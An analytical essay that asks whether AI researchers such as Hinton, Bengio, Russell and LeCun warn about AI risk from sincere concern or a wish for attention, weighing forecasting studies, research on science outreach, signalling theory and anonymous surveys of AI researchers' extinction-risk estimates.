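In a conversation reported by Sun (2025) in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, Geoffrey Hinton said that guilty regret is for people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, and that he didn't. He had expected AI to be mainly good for health care, education and productivity, and said he would do the same again with the same knowledge. He does regret a bit that AI is coming faster than anyone expected, perhaps too fast for people to work out how to live with it. In January 2026, according to the Greek site Newsbomb, he told Newsnight that it made him very sad to have spent his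 life developing something so dangerous while people don't take the danger seriously enough, but that he would not undo his work.

His remark in November 2026 that we might have been better off never developing AI is not a retraction of this, because whether he made a reasonable decision in the 1970s and whether the world would be better without AI are separate questions. He also kept the remark conditional, adding that his gut feeling was that people are still in control.

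Hinton plays down his part in inventing AI, which would not help him if he wanted his warnings to make his invention seem greater. He told the same interviewer in 2025 that the media love to attribute everything to one person, and that in science this is "nearly always nonsense". Cho makes the same complaint about hero stories, and Hinton is one of their heroes. Physics would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein, Hinton said, but without him AI "might have been delayed a week or two". That is surely too modest, since he stuck with neural networks when most of his field didn't.

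Hinton's modesty about his role in AI also lets him disclaim blame. He immediately went on to say that he doesn't feel very guilty, because his choosing to work on AI made little difference. His disclaimers count against the idea that he warns in order to look like a great inventor, but they are also what one would expect from a man who finds it painful to think he has done harm.

Hinton also declines credit on matters that have nothing to do with blame. In his conversation with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he admits to millions of listeners that he was slow to recognise a risk other people saw 20 years ago, which seems an unlikely admission from someone who wants to be remembered as a prophet. In CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says he had hoped to win a Nobel for explaining the brain and never did explain it,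 "but I won one anyway".

The future he worries about isn't always grand, either. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* quotes him describing what failure might look like: mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor, and a society torn apart. That would be a serious disaster, but economists could have said the same of earlier machines, and it does little to make neural networks seem like the most powerful invention in history.

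"I don't really care about my legacy," Hinton told Toronto Life in 2023, adding that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to squander it, since nobody can take it with them. Anyone can say this, but it carries more weight from Hinton because he had been told that speaking out could harm his reputation. Before he went public, Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his dealings with the press at Google, told him that joining people who predict the end of the world could overshadow everything else he had achieved. Brindle now works for a firm that invests in AI, but the advice was sensible and Hinton ignored it.

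His remark in the 2026 documentary about a duty to use his reputation may reflect this concern. Știrile ProTV translated it as using the reputation to the full, but the Greek site iefimerida translated it as risking all of it. The Greek version is closer to what he told Toronto Life.

### Forecasting great events within one's own lifetime

Concern for one's place in history could also affect the dates scientists predict for advanced AI. A scientist who wants to live through a turning point in history may expect it to come before he dies. The writer Kevin Kelly called this tendency the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* retells how she looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn 70. The years matched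 in every case. Kelly heard the story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether people predict that human-level AI will arrive around the time they themselves are expected to die. Their database contained 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date. In 55 cases they could estimate how long the predictor would live, and they measured the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's expected death. If the pattern held exactly, every gap would be zero.

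Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier version of the analysis, the figure was 6 out of 37, or 16 per cent. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance.

AI Impacts later checked the same database and got a similar result. If everyone expected AI in the year of their own death, and everyone lived to about the same age, a person one year older would expect it one year sooner. The correlation between age and years until AI would then be close to −1, the lowest possible value. AI Impacts found −0.017, which is practically zero.

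Armstrong and Sotala found slightly more support for a rival suspicion, that experts always put AI about twenty years away, near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong before they retire. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, which they call weak evidence. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a spreadsheet mistake behind their separate conclusion that experts predict no differently from anyone else, and they agreed with her. A mistake in sorting experts from non-experts could also affect the 62 predictions, so the evidence may be even weaker than they thought, though it shouldn't matter for the comparison with lifespans.

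The usual explanation for the law is that people hope technology will save them from dying. AI Impacts suggests that the law might therefore apply to copying minds into computers but not to human-level AI. The explanation makes even less sense for a scientist who thinks AI might kill him. He would have to be attracted by the importance of the moment instead.

In 2023 Hinton, then 75, thought AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. The middle of that range falls when he would be about 87, roughly the age a man of 75 can expect to reach, so his forecast taken alone seems to fit the pattern. But Bengio, who is 16 years younger, gave the same range for human-level AI that year, and its middle falls when he would be about 71. If hopes about their own lifetimes had set the dates, Bengio's should have been later. The two men talk to each other, and Bengio's essay draws on a lecture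 of Hinton's, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the dates are right. Hinton told the Telegraph in October 2026 that he worries about AI mostly for his children's sake, according to Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*.

### What Szilard wrote in private

Historians can't yet read Hinton's or Bengio's private letters, but they can read those of the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was doing similar research in Paris, to suggest that physicists stop publishing certain results on uranium, because he feared the work could lead to extremely dangerous bombs in the hands of certain governments. Joliot-Curie published anyway. Szilard's private warning matched what he later said in public, and he was asking for less attention to everyone's research, including his own.

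Bengio's essay quotes a different passage by Szilard, about 1939. Szilard recalls that Enrico Fermi saw a 10 per cent possibility of a chain reaction and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while he himself thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. The argument is good and Bengio uses it well, but Szilard told the story after events had proved him right, when he had a reputation to look after, so the letter to Joliot-Curie is better evidence of his motives.

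## What a scientist loses by warning

A scientist who warns about AI may lose some of his colleagues' respect and some of the public's trust, and interviews take time he could spend on research. A critic who says that Hinton or Bengio warns for personal gain is therefore claiming that the gains outweigh these losses.

### Fame and standing among scientists

The best-known loss is of standing among other researchers, through the "Sagan effect", their belief that the more famous a scientist is with the public, the worse his research must be. It is named after Carl Sagan, the American astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*. According to Science Friday's *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the ‘Celebrity Scientist’*, fame damaged Sagan's standing. Harvard denied him tenure, the National Academy of Sciences rejected him, and influential colleagues complained that he spent too much time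 on The Tonight Show. Discover's *Kinship With The Stars* also suggests that his success as a populariser may have kept him out of the academy.

The dates suggest that fame is a likelier reason for Sagan's rejection by the National Academy of Sciences than by Harvard. Harvard denied Sagan tenure in the late 1960s, several years before he first appeared on The Tonight Show, while the academy's members voted against him in 1992, when he was one of the most famous scientists in America. If his colleagues thought fame had stopped him doing research, they were wrong. AbiGhannam and Dudo's *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists’ commitment to engage* cites his biographers' calculation that he averaged one peer-reviewed paper a month from 1957 to 1996.

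Sagan was an unusual case, and larger studies have found little sign of a penalty for outreach. Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, analysed the records of several thousand scientists at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those who did outreach were also more active academically, and the outreach had almost no effect on their careers. AbiGhannam and Dudo cite a study of 13 countries in which academics who wrote more popular science also published more research.

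These results don't show that outreach is safe for everyone. Productive scientists may simply get more invitations to speak. CNRS researchers also hold permanent posts, so their colleagues can't deny them tenure as punishment, as an American department could.

A few scientists can also lose a lot even when the average loss is close to zero. The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde published 13 academic papers and 29 popular articles in a year. Her annual review called her publishing rate "stellar" but unbalanced. She then asked other prominent neuroscientists who communicate with the public how doing so had affected them. Most reported no net penalty or reward, but a few described rejected grants and refused nominations for tenure.

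Many scientists still expect a penalty for public engagement. In a 2006 survey by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, some said it was for people "not good enough for an academic career". Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* concludes from the few existing studies that the Sagan effect is still a problem, but the French figures don't support so gloomy a reading. The bioethicist Caplan (2025), in *How stupid has science been?*, blames American science for losing public support by disparaging its public communicators.

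AbiGhannam and Dudo interviewed 13 winners and finalists of an American award for early-career scientists who engage with the public. Nearly all had heard colleagues call this work a "waste of time" or a "distraction". Some coped by publishing more research than they needed to and not telling colleagues about their outreach. The sample would not include anyone whose career hadn't survived.

AbiGhannam and Dudo also describe research by Rödder, who found that colleagues approve of a visible scientist if his research is credible, he holds a prominent post and journalists approached him first. Hinton's research was credible, but he had just given up his post at Google when he began his warnings in earnest, and he arranged for a newspaper to report his departure. Bengio had the backing of an institute, but he wrote essays and signed letters without waiting for journalists to approach him. By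 Rödder's criteria, both men took some risk of losing their colleagues' approval.

Hinton won his Nobel and Bengio was made chair of the international report on AI after they had given their warnings, which suggests that they didn't lose much. However, outreach studies mostly cover scientists who explain their subject, which gives colleagues little reason to take offence. A scientist who says that his colleagues' work could kill everyone should expect more hostility.

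### The habit of understatement

Scientists who expect colleagues to dislike alarm may say less than they believe. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists do this, although their opponents usually accuse them of exaggerating. The paper calls the habit "erring on the side of least drama".

Their evidence comes from comparing earlier projections with what happened. For example, satellites showed the sea rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had been less than 2 millimetres. They also discuss the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out the most frightening possibility, a future acceleration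 in the flow of ice, because the IPCC's scientists didn't think they understood it well enough to put a number on it.

Brysse and colleagues trace the habit to the values of science itself, such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion. A scientist who sounds frightened seems to have lost objectivity. Another of their cases, ozone loss over the Arctic, shows how a false alarm can harm those who raise it. In February 1992 NASA announced that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere that winter. The upper atmosphere then warmed, no hole appeared, and critics accused the agency of frightening people to protect its budget. Researchers measured a severe loss of Arctic ozone in 2011, when few people remembered the quarrel.

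The argument has weaknesses. A low projection can be an ordinary mistake, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC has sometimes erred in the other direction. For example, its 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. The IPCC also writes by committee, and a committee tends to remove whatever its most cautious member won't accept, a constraint Hinton doesn't face when he speaks on television.

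Even so, he has shown some of the same caution. In May 2023 he told Lazarus that he didn't want to give a number for the risk that AI would wipe out billions of people. When pressed, he offered 50 per cent as a "very sloppy" summary of Pascal's advice on what to say when one understands very little. He later settled on 10 to 20 per cent, which is still alarming, but somebody competing for headlines would have kept the higher figure.

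The model of shading, in which each extra point of stated risk brings a scientist some attention, can also include his colleagues' dislike of drama. Suppose each extra point gains him 5 units of attention from the public but loses him 2 units of respect from his colleagues, for a net gain of 3. With the penalty for departing from his own belief still set at 1, he now overstates the risk by three points instead of five. A young researcher whom journalists never call might gain 1 unit and lose 4, so she would understate the risk by three points.

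### Trust after taking a side

The public might also stop trusting a scientist who campaigns. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues tested this on 1,235 Americans in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They invented a climate scientist called Dave Wilson and showed each participant his biography and one of six posts from his Facebook page, chosen at random. In the mildest post, he reported a research finding. In others, he described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of different policies, or called for action in general. In the two strongest, he asked for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants or for more nuclear power stations. Participants then rated how credible he was and how much they trusted climate scientists as a group.

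Wilson's credibility was about equally high for five of the six posts, and fell only when he asked for nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ significantly between posts. Asking for limits on power plants was just as political as asking for nuclear energy but didn't lower his credibility, so advocacy in itself did him little harm. People may have objected to the nuclear policy, or may not have expected a climate scientist to recommend it.

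If this result carries over to AI, Hinton can ask for a regulator without losing much trust. That would weaken one defence of scientists who warn, that they knowingly sacrifice their credibility with the public. But participants saw a single post from a man they had never heard of, and nobody was attacking him. None of the posts said that everyone might die, and Kotcher and colleagues didn't ask other scientists what they thought of Wilson.

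Hinton also says things that no version of Wilson said. In October 2026 he called Donald Trump a corrupt, senile felon, and in November he said that he didn't trust Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at all. Remarks like these bring headlines, but they probably lose him the attention of many Americans whose government he is trying to persuade.

### Attacks from people in AI

Margaret Mitchell, who once led Google's AI ethics team, made one of the most personal criticisms of Hinton in the week his departure from Google became news. Associated Press' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* reports that she was upset he hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power at the company, especially after December 2020, when Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her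 resignation. Google forced Mitchell out soon afterwards.

Mitchell also said that discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography were already hurting people, and that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to skip over them "to worry about something farther off".

On CNN that month, Hinton said that Gebru and her colleagues' concerns were rather different from his and less serious for humanity's survival, and that it is easier to speak up after leaving a company. The concerns were different, but his reply doesn't answer Mitchell's complaint that a famous man inside Google might have helped two colleagues at little risk to himself.

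Mitchell accused Hinton of staying silent, not of seeking attention, and her criticism doesn't show that his fear of AI was insincere. A scientist who wanted attention could have had plenty in 2020 by taking Gebru's side. Hinton gave a likelier explanation for his silence when he told Lazarus that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say. He also told Lazarus that he left Google partly so that he could praise its conduct more credibly.

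A criticism like hers harms Hinton about as much whether he puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent or 50. In the model, such a loss can stop a scientist speaking but doesn't change the figure he gives if he does speak. The scientist who believed 5 per cent and said 10 got 50 units of attention and suffered 12.5 of discomfort, a net gain of 37.5. If speaking also brings a denunciation that takes away 30 units, he still speaks and still says 10 per cent. If it takes away 40, he says nothing. A colleague who believes 30 per cent would say 35, for a net gain of 162.5, so she speaks either way. Personal attacks therefore silence mildly worried scientists first and leave the public listening to the most worried, whose warnings are no more accurate than before.

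Other critics thought Hinton's warnings were nonsense. Aidan Gomez, who helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, told the Associated Press that fears of extinction were "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. He thought such talk harmed practical work on policy. Gomez now runs Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. Hinton said he had no plans to sell his stake, so the disagreement doesn't seem to have ended their relationship.

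Even Bengio, who said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, added that simply saying "We're doomed" wasn't going to help and called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person". LeCun has been much ruder about AI warnings, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismisses Hinton's predictions altogether. All this is unpleasant, but these critics can't threaten Hinton's salary, laboratory or chances of promotion, because he no longer has any of these to lose.

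### Time and distress

Interviews take time, and a younger scientist who gave them would write fewer papers. In *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, 31 per cent of the scientists interviewed blamed universities for poor outreach. They said that the pressure to do research left them little time for anything else, and that outreach counted for little when they applied for tenure. Hinton, who was already finding technical work harder, gave up less than they would have. Bengio was 59 in 2023 and still running an institute, so the hours he has spent on policy are a much larger sacrifice than Hinton's.

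Bengio has also described the pain of doubting the value of his life's work, and Hinton has described losing sleep for months. Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence* recounts an interview Hinton gave to MIT Technology Review in the spring of 2023. He said that when people judge the chance of something bad, such as a serious illness in the family, an optimist says 5 per cent, a pessimist says it is bound to happen, and a mildly depressed person says perhaps 40 per cent and is usually right. He added that he was mildly depressed himself.

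Scientists who lose sleep over AI do so because of what they believe, and would lose it even if they told nobody. Their lost sleep is therefore mainly relevant to whether the belief came from motivated reasoning. People usually talk themselves into beliefs that make them feel better, and this one made both men feel worse. A critic could answer that the belief also had benefits, such as a sense of purpose. Low mood might also have raised Hinton's estimate of the risk, even without media attention. Psychologists call the idea that mildly depressed people judge more accurately "depressive realism", and a 2022 study failed to replicate it.

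The distress that comes from speaking out follows public attacks. *Public backlash against science communicators* reviews studies in which scholars who had faced criticism and harassment reported stress, anxiety and fear for their reputations. Some began to censor themselves, but others became more determined to communicate. Those in the second group might have left the field long ago if attacks put them off. Hinton has had more practice than most at facing criticism, because he spent decades defending neural networks against people who thought the approach was hopeless.

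### A reputation to use up

In the 2026 documentary, Hinton speaks of a duty to put his reputation into warning about AI, and two translations of his words imply different sacrifices. In iefimerida's Greek version he risks his whole reputation, which implies that he expects he might lose it. In Știrile ProTV's Romanian version he uses it "to the end", so he might finish with more than he started with. In either case, a critic can reply that he happens to enjoy the duty.

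So far he hasn't used much of it up. He drew more journalists in 2026 than in 2023, and each attack on him gives producers another reason to invite him to respond. Colleagues' disapproval of a television appearance doesn't reduce its audience, and a scientist who cares mainly about the public may hardly notice it. Scientists who care most about their colleagues' opinion will feel it as a heavy loss and are probably less likely to speak at all.

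Scientists early in their careers have much less reputation to draw on. The Scientist's *Can You Promote Science Without Losing Respect?*, written soon after Sagan's death in December 1996, describes how senior scientists tried to persuade their juniors that they could popularise science without harming their careers, but the juniors remained doubtful. The physicist Sean Carroll was doing public work when his university denied him tenure. He later advised colleagues that academics admire a hobby such as skydiving but resent one that resembles academic work, because they think it takes time from real science. A young AI researcher who warns about extinction also depends on a few companies and laboratories for her next job, and some of the people who run them think the warning is foolish.

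Gebru's case shows that even a severe loss can bring a gain elsewhere. She lost her job at Google, then founded her own research institute, and in 2022 TIME named her one of the hundred most influential people in the world. She warned about present harms, and she did so without a Nobel Prize or a pension to fall back on. Few people who lose a job that way receive such recognition, and the others are hard to count because they are rarely interviewed.

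## Telling sincere concern from the wish for attention

A scientist who is afraid of AI and one who simply enjoys attention both have good reason to accept every interview, give speeches, sign letters and return to the same television programme a year later. This evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it is about equally probable under either explanation. If four in five frightened laureates and four in five vain ones would give sixty interviews in a year, then learning that a laureate gave sixty should not change an observer's estimate of whether he is frightened or vain.

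A critic says Hinton's busy schedule proves he likes attention, and an admirer says keeping that schedule at 78 proves his devotion. The schedule fits either motive, so to tell them apart an observer has to find something that a worried scientist would do and an attention seeker wouldn't.

### Acts that cost a pretender more

The economist Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* examines a similar problem in hiring, where employers can see an applicant's education but not his ability. In a slightly adapted version of his example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and an ordinary worker is worth 1. For an ordinary applicant, the effort of a year of college is as bad as losing 1 in pay, and for an able applicant it is half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a year and a half of college and 1 to everyone else. An ordinary applicant who studied would end up with 2 minus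 1.5, or 0.5, so he skips college and takes the 1. An able applicant who studies ends up with 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, so she goes. The employer can then tell them apart, even if college teaches nothing.

If college cost them both 0.75, both would study, and the employer couldn't use the diploma to tell them apart. If it cost them both 1.5, neither would study. So even a large cost separates sincere people from pretenders only if it burdens the pretenders more or brings them less in return.

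A resignation can signal sincere concern in the same way, because it requires a sacrifice. Suppose anyone who leaves a good job loses 10 units of well-being. A frightened scientist gains 12 units of relief from no longer helping to build something she fears, so she leaves. A colleague who isn't afraid gains no relief and stays. But if newspapers make heroes of people who quit AI companies, the colleague might gain 12 units from the attention and leave too. A front-page resignation is therefore weaker evidence of sincere concern than one that nobody notices, but the public only hears about the first kind.

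An attention seeker should find it hardest to fake acts that lose him attention, such as turning down an interview or correcting a flattering story. Hinton's correction of the story about why he left Google is probably better evidence of his motives than the departure itself, although he was already so famous that he had little to lose by it.

### What an observer could look for

One check is whether the warning came before the reward. If a scientist was worried in 1995, when no television producer would have cared, television can't have caused the worry. But people also act on rewards they expect, and by early 2023 any well-known AI researcher could see that reporters wanted to talk to him. Early concern also doesn't rule out later exaggeration. A scientist may begin out of fear, discover that he likes audiences, and by his third year describe a 5 per cent risk as 10 per cent.

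Letters, diaries and friends' memories can show whether a scientist says the same thing in private as in public. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If he is right, these people understate the risk in public. But the claim depends on his reliability as a witness, and he had just accused their companies of gambling with people's lives.

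Even in private, a scientist whose friends all worry about AI may win their respect by worrying a little more than they do. Private remarks can expose someone who lies in public, but not a motivated reasoner, who believes what he says. Anonymity doesn't fully solve the problem either, since economic forecasters often gave an anonymous survey the same figure they had already prepared for the public.

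People find sacrifice the most convincing check of sincerity. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote during the argument over Coxon's resignation that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of everyone surviving. Zeteo's writers asked whether he would do so when the company sold shares to the public. Nobody can take up his offer, so he gave up nothing by making it, though he may well mean it. Daniel Kokotajlo's case is stronger, because when he left OpenAI in 2024 he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take his equity back. Even so, a sacrifice shows how strongly someone holds a belief, but not how he came to hold it. People have given up a great deal for false beliefs, and some of them liked being martyrs.

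Sincere scientists should revise their estimates as the evidence changes, sometimes downward. Someone who wanted headlines would be quicker to raise an estimate than to lower it. But scientists disagree on what counts as evidence of extinction risk, so an estimate that never changes may just mean that the scientist has seen nothing relevant. A dramatic change of mind can also attract attention, as Hinton's did, so a downward revision that hardly anyone reports is the best evidence of sincerity a revision can give.

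Some critics would rather judge the claims than the person. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove, or it becomes like a religious argument. A scientist who predicts a specific event by a specific date risks embarrassment if it doesn't happen, and that risk should worry him more if he doesn't believe the prediction.

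At least part of the fear can be stated as a claim that can later be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated in the spring of 2026 the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 70 per cent. The outcome will show which forecasters were accurate, but not which scientists were sincere, because a sincere scientist can be wrong and one seeking attention can be right by luck.

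Lastly, if optimism would have brought the scientist just as many invitations, a wish for invitations can't explain why he chose to warn instead. This argument is good in principle, but no one can observe the career he would have had as an optimist. The nearest substitutes are other scientists' careers, and no two scientists are alike enough for a reliable comparison. An optimist such as Demis Hassabis, for instance, also has a company to run.

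### Putting the evidence together

Weak evidence can still add up. Suppose an observer thinks a scientist is as likely to be sincere as to want attention, so she starts with odds of 1 to 1. For each thing she learns about him, she multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she thinks it would be if he were sincere. She learns that he resigned before he warned anyone, and gives that a ratio of 2. She reads old letters in which he expresses the same worry, and gives those a ratio of 4. She also learns that he lowered his estimate after a study he relied on turned out to be wrong, and gives that a ratio of 1.5. The odds are now 2 × 4 × 1.5, or 12 to 1, which is a 92 per cent chance that he is sincere.

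Then she hears that he was going to retire that spring anyway. A vain man would have left too, so the first ratio falls to 1, and the odds fall to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. Losing the most dramatic piece of evidence hardly matters because most of her confidence came from the letters. If she also learned that the friend had forged the letters, the odds would fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

All these inputs are invented, and someone with different prior beliefs would get a different answer. A critic who started at 4 to 1 against sincerity would finish at 3 to 1 in favour (75 per cent) with all the evidence, and at 60 per cent after learning about the retirement. Multiplying is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A scientist planning a second career warning the public about AI might both resign and write letters with his biographers in mind, so the two together would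 count for less than the factor of 8 that the observer gave them.

The sum's biggest weakness is that it compares sincere concern with only one alternative. Suppose she considers three kinds of scientist, all equally likely at the start: a sincere one, one who shades his estimate, and a motivated reasoner. The motivated reasoner is as likely as the sincere scientist to resign and write worried letters, because he is worried too. Only the willingness to revise counts against him. The weights are then 12 for the sincere scientist, 8 for the motivated reasoner and 1 for the shader, or about 57, 38 and 5 per cent. The evidence therefore makes pretence unlikely, but self-deception remains quite likely.

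Sincere concern and the wish for attention can exist in the same person. A scientist might privately put the risk at 8 per cent, enjoy the publicity and say 10 in public, and have reached 8 partly because his new friends are worried. It makes more sense to ask how much his statements would change without the publicity, though nobody can test this.

### The same tests for all four

| | Hinton | Bengio | Russell | LeCun |
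|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke before the reward | Before his Nobel, after ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Yes, from 1995 | Yes, calm in print by 2019 |
| Same view in private | Gave safety researchers a higher figure | Mostly his own account | Little known | Says he argued inside Meta for open release |
| Sacrifice | Small, as he was retiring | Research time, leadership of Mila | Small | Small |
| Revision | Lowered his figure for colleagues who disagreed | More alarmed in 2023, more hopeful by 2026 | Same core argument since 2014 | Surprised by progress in text, still calm |
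| Checkable claims | A large incident by the end of 2027 | Human-level AI between 2028 and 2043 | Mostly conditional claims | No human-level AI before 2031 |
| Rival message | Could have celebrated AI | Could have kept making AI more capable | Could have praised his textbook's subject | Could have joined Hinton and Bengio |

Russell does best on timing, since his textbook raised the question long before it could bring him an audience. He has given up less than Bengio for his views, and he rarely makes forecasts specific enough to check. His argument is about what follows from giving a machine a fixed objective, and a new chatbot doesn't change that logic much. This helps explain his consistency, though a critic might call it stubbornness.

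Bengio's sacrifice is the most convincing of the four, since he gave up work he was extremely good at. He has also changed his mind in both directions, and his recent hopefulness is unlikely to make headlines. His timing is weak evidence, because by the spring of 2023 a Turing Award winner with fears about AI could be confident that people would listen.

Hinton passes fewer tests of sincerity than his admirers suppose. His resignation is weak evidence. He gave AI safety researchers a higher estimate of the risk than he gives the public, but they are also an audience that respects a high number. The remaining evidence in his favour is a series of small admissions that made him look less heroic. Each is only slightly more likely to come from a sincere person than from one seeking attention, but he has made many of them.

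The same questions apply to LeCun. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he told the journalist Steven Levy, on stage at the VivaTech fair in Paris, about weekly debates among Meta's leaders over whether to release the language model Llama 2 for anyone to use. He said that he and the company's technology chief argued vehemently for release. Someone who secretly feared AI would be unlikely to have done that, which suggests that his public confidence is sincere. However, this is his own account, given to an audience that liked him. At the same event he called anyone who blocks AI because it seems dangerous a "medieval obscurantist", a remark that could reflect either a wish for attention or sincere impatience.

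He also makes checkable claims more readily than the other three. In April 2026 he told a packed hall that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI, but would not have reached it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS". His own company is pursuing a rival approach, so the forecast serves his interests, but he will look foolish if it proves wrong.

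His forecasts are mostly about how AI will develop, though, so he could be wrong about them and still be right that AI will be safe. He told LeCun and Manyika's readers that there is "no question" machines will one day match people in every domain. He says he was surprised that simple prediction worked so well on text, after he had spent a decade or more trying to make it work on video. He hasn't explained why that surprise shouldn't affect his confidence about safety. Hinton had a similar surprise and became frightened, and either reaction could be honest.

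None of the four seems to privately believe the opposite of what he says. The tests can't show how much each man's social circle, or the story he tells about his life, shaped his beliefs, and this applies to LeCun as much as to the others.

### Researchers whom nobody interviews

Another approach is to ask people who have no fame to gain. If the wish for attention had pushed Hinton's estimate far upwards, it should be well above the estimates of ordinary researchers who answer the same kind of question anonymously.

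AI Impacts has asked AI researchers such questions four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third survey, from October 2023. AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading conferences and journals the year before. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, promised to anonymise the results and offered $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) answered.

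Every respondent divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5 per cent, and the average was 9. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent. Each person also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median for each question was either 5 or 10 per cent.

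Some journalists thought these figures misleading, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent who finished the survey was asked about the subject in two differently worded questions, and that the four versions drew similar answers. This answers the suspicion that one badly worded question produced the result, but it doesn't show that the researchers had thought hard about their estimates. Only 10.3 per cent said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought more gave higher estimates of disaster, perhaps because they understood the danger better, or perhaps because worried people think about it more.

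Respondents to the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, were more worried. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, about 10 per cent, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or severe loss of power was 10 per cent, and the average was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

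Much of the doubling of the median in fourteen months comes from people's preference for round numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer to the same question was already 16.2 per cent in 2023. That year 47 per cent of people answered about 10 per cent or more, and a year later roughly half did. This small shift was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

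Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is therefore unremarkable. About half of the researchers in the fourth survey gave less than 10 per cent, and a quarter gave at least 25. The comparison is rough, because the survey counted a permanent loss of power as well as extinction. LeCun's view is also common, since 42 per cent of the 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance below 5 per cent.

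Grace and colleagues also report that seniority had little effect on the estimate in the 2023 survey. So eminence doesn't seem to make researchers gloomier when they answer anonymously. However, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only about 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average, and there are far too few laureates to affect the comparison.

The anonymous researchers were probably not repeating what they had heard from Hinton. In 2016 and in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and before Hinton's warnings, the median for an extremely bad outcome was the same 5 per cent. Between 2022 and 2023, while newspapers were covering Hinton widely, the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the proportion of people giving at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. AI Impacts invited people from more conferences in 2023, but those from the two original conferences gave much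 the same answers as everybody else.

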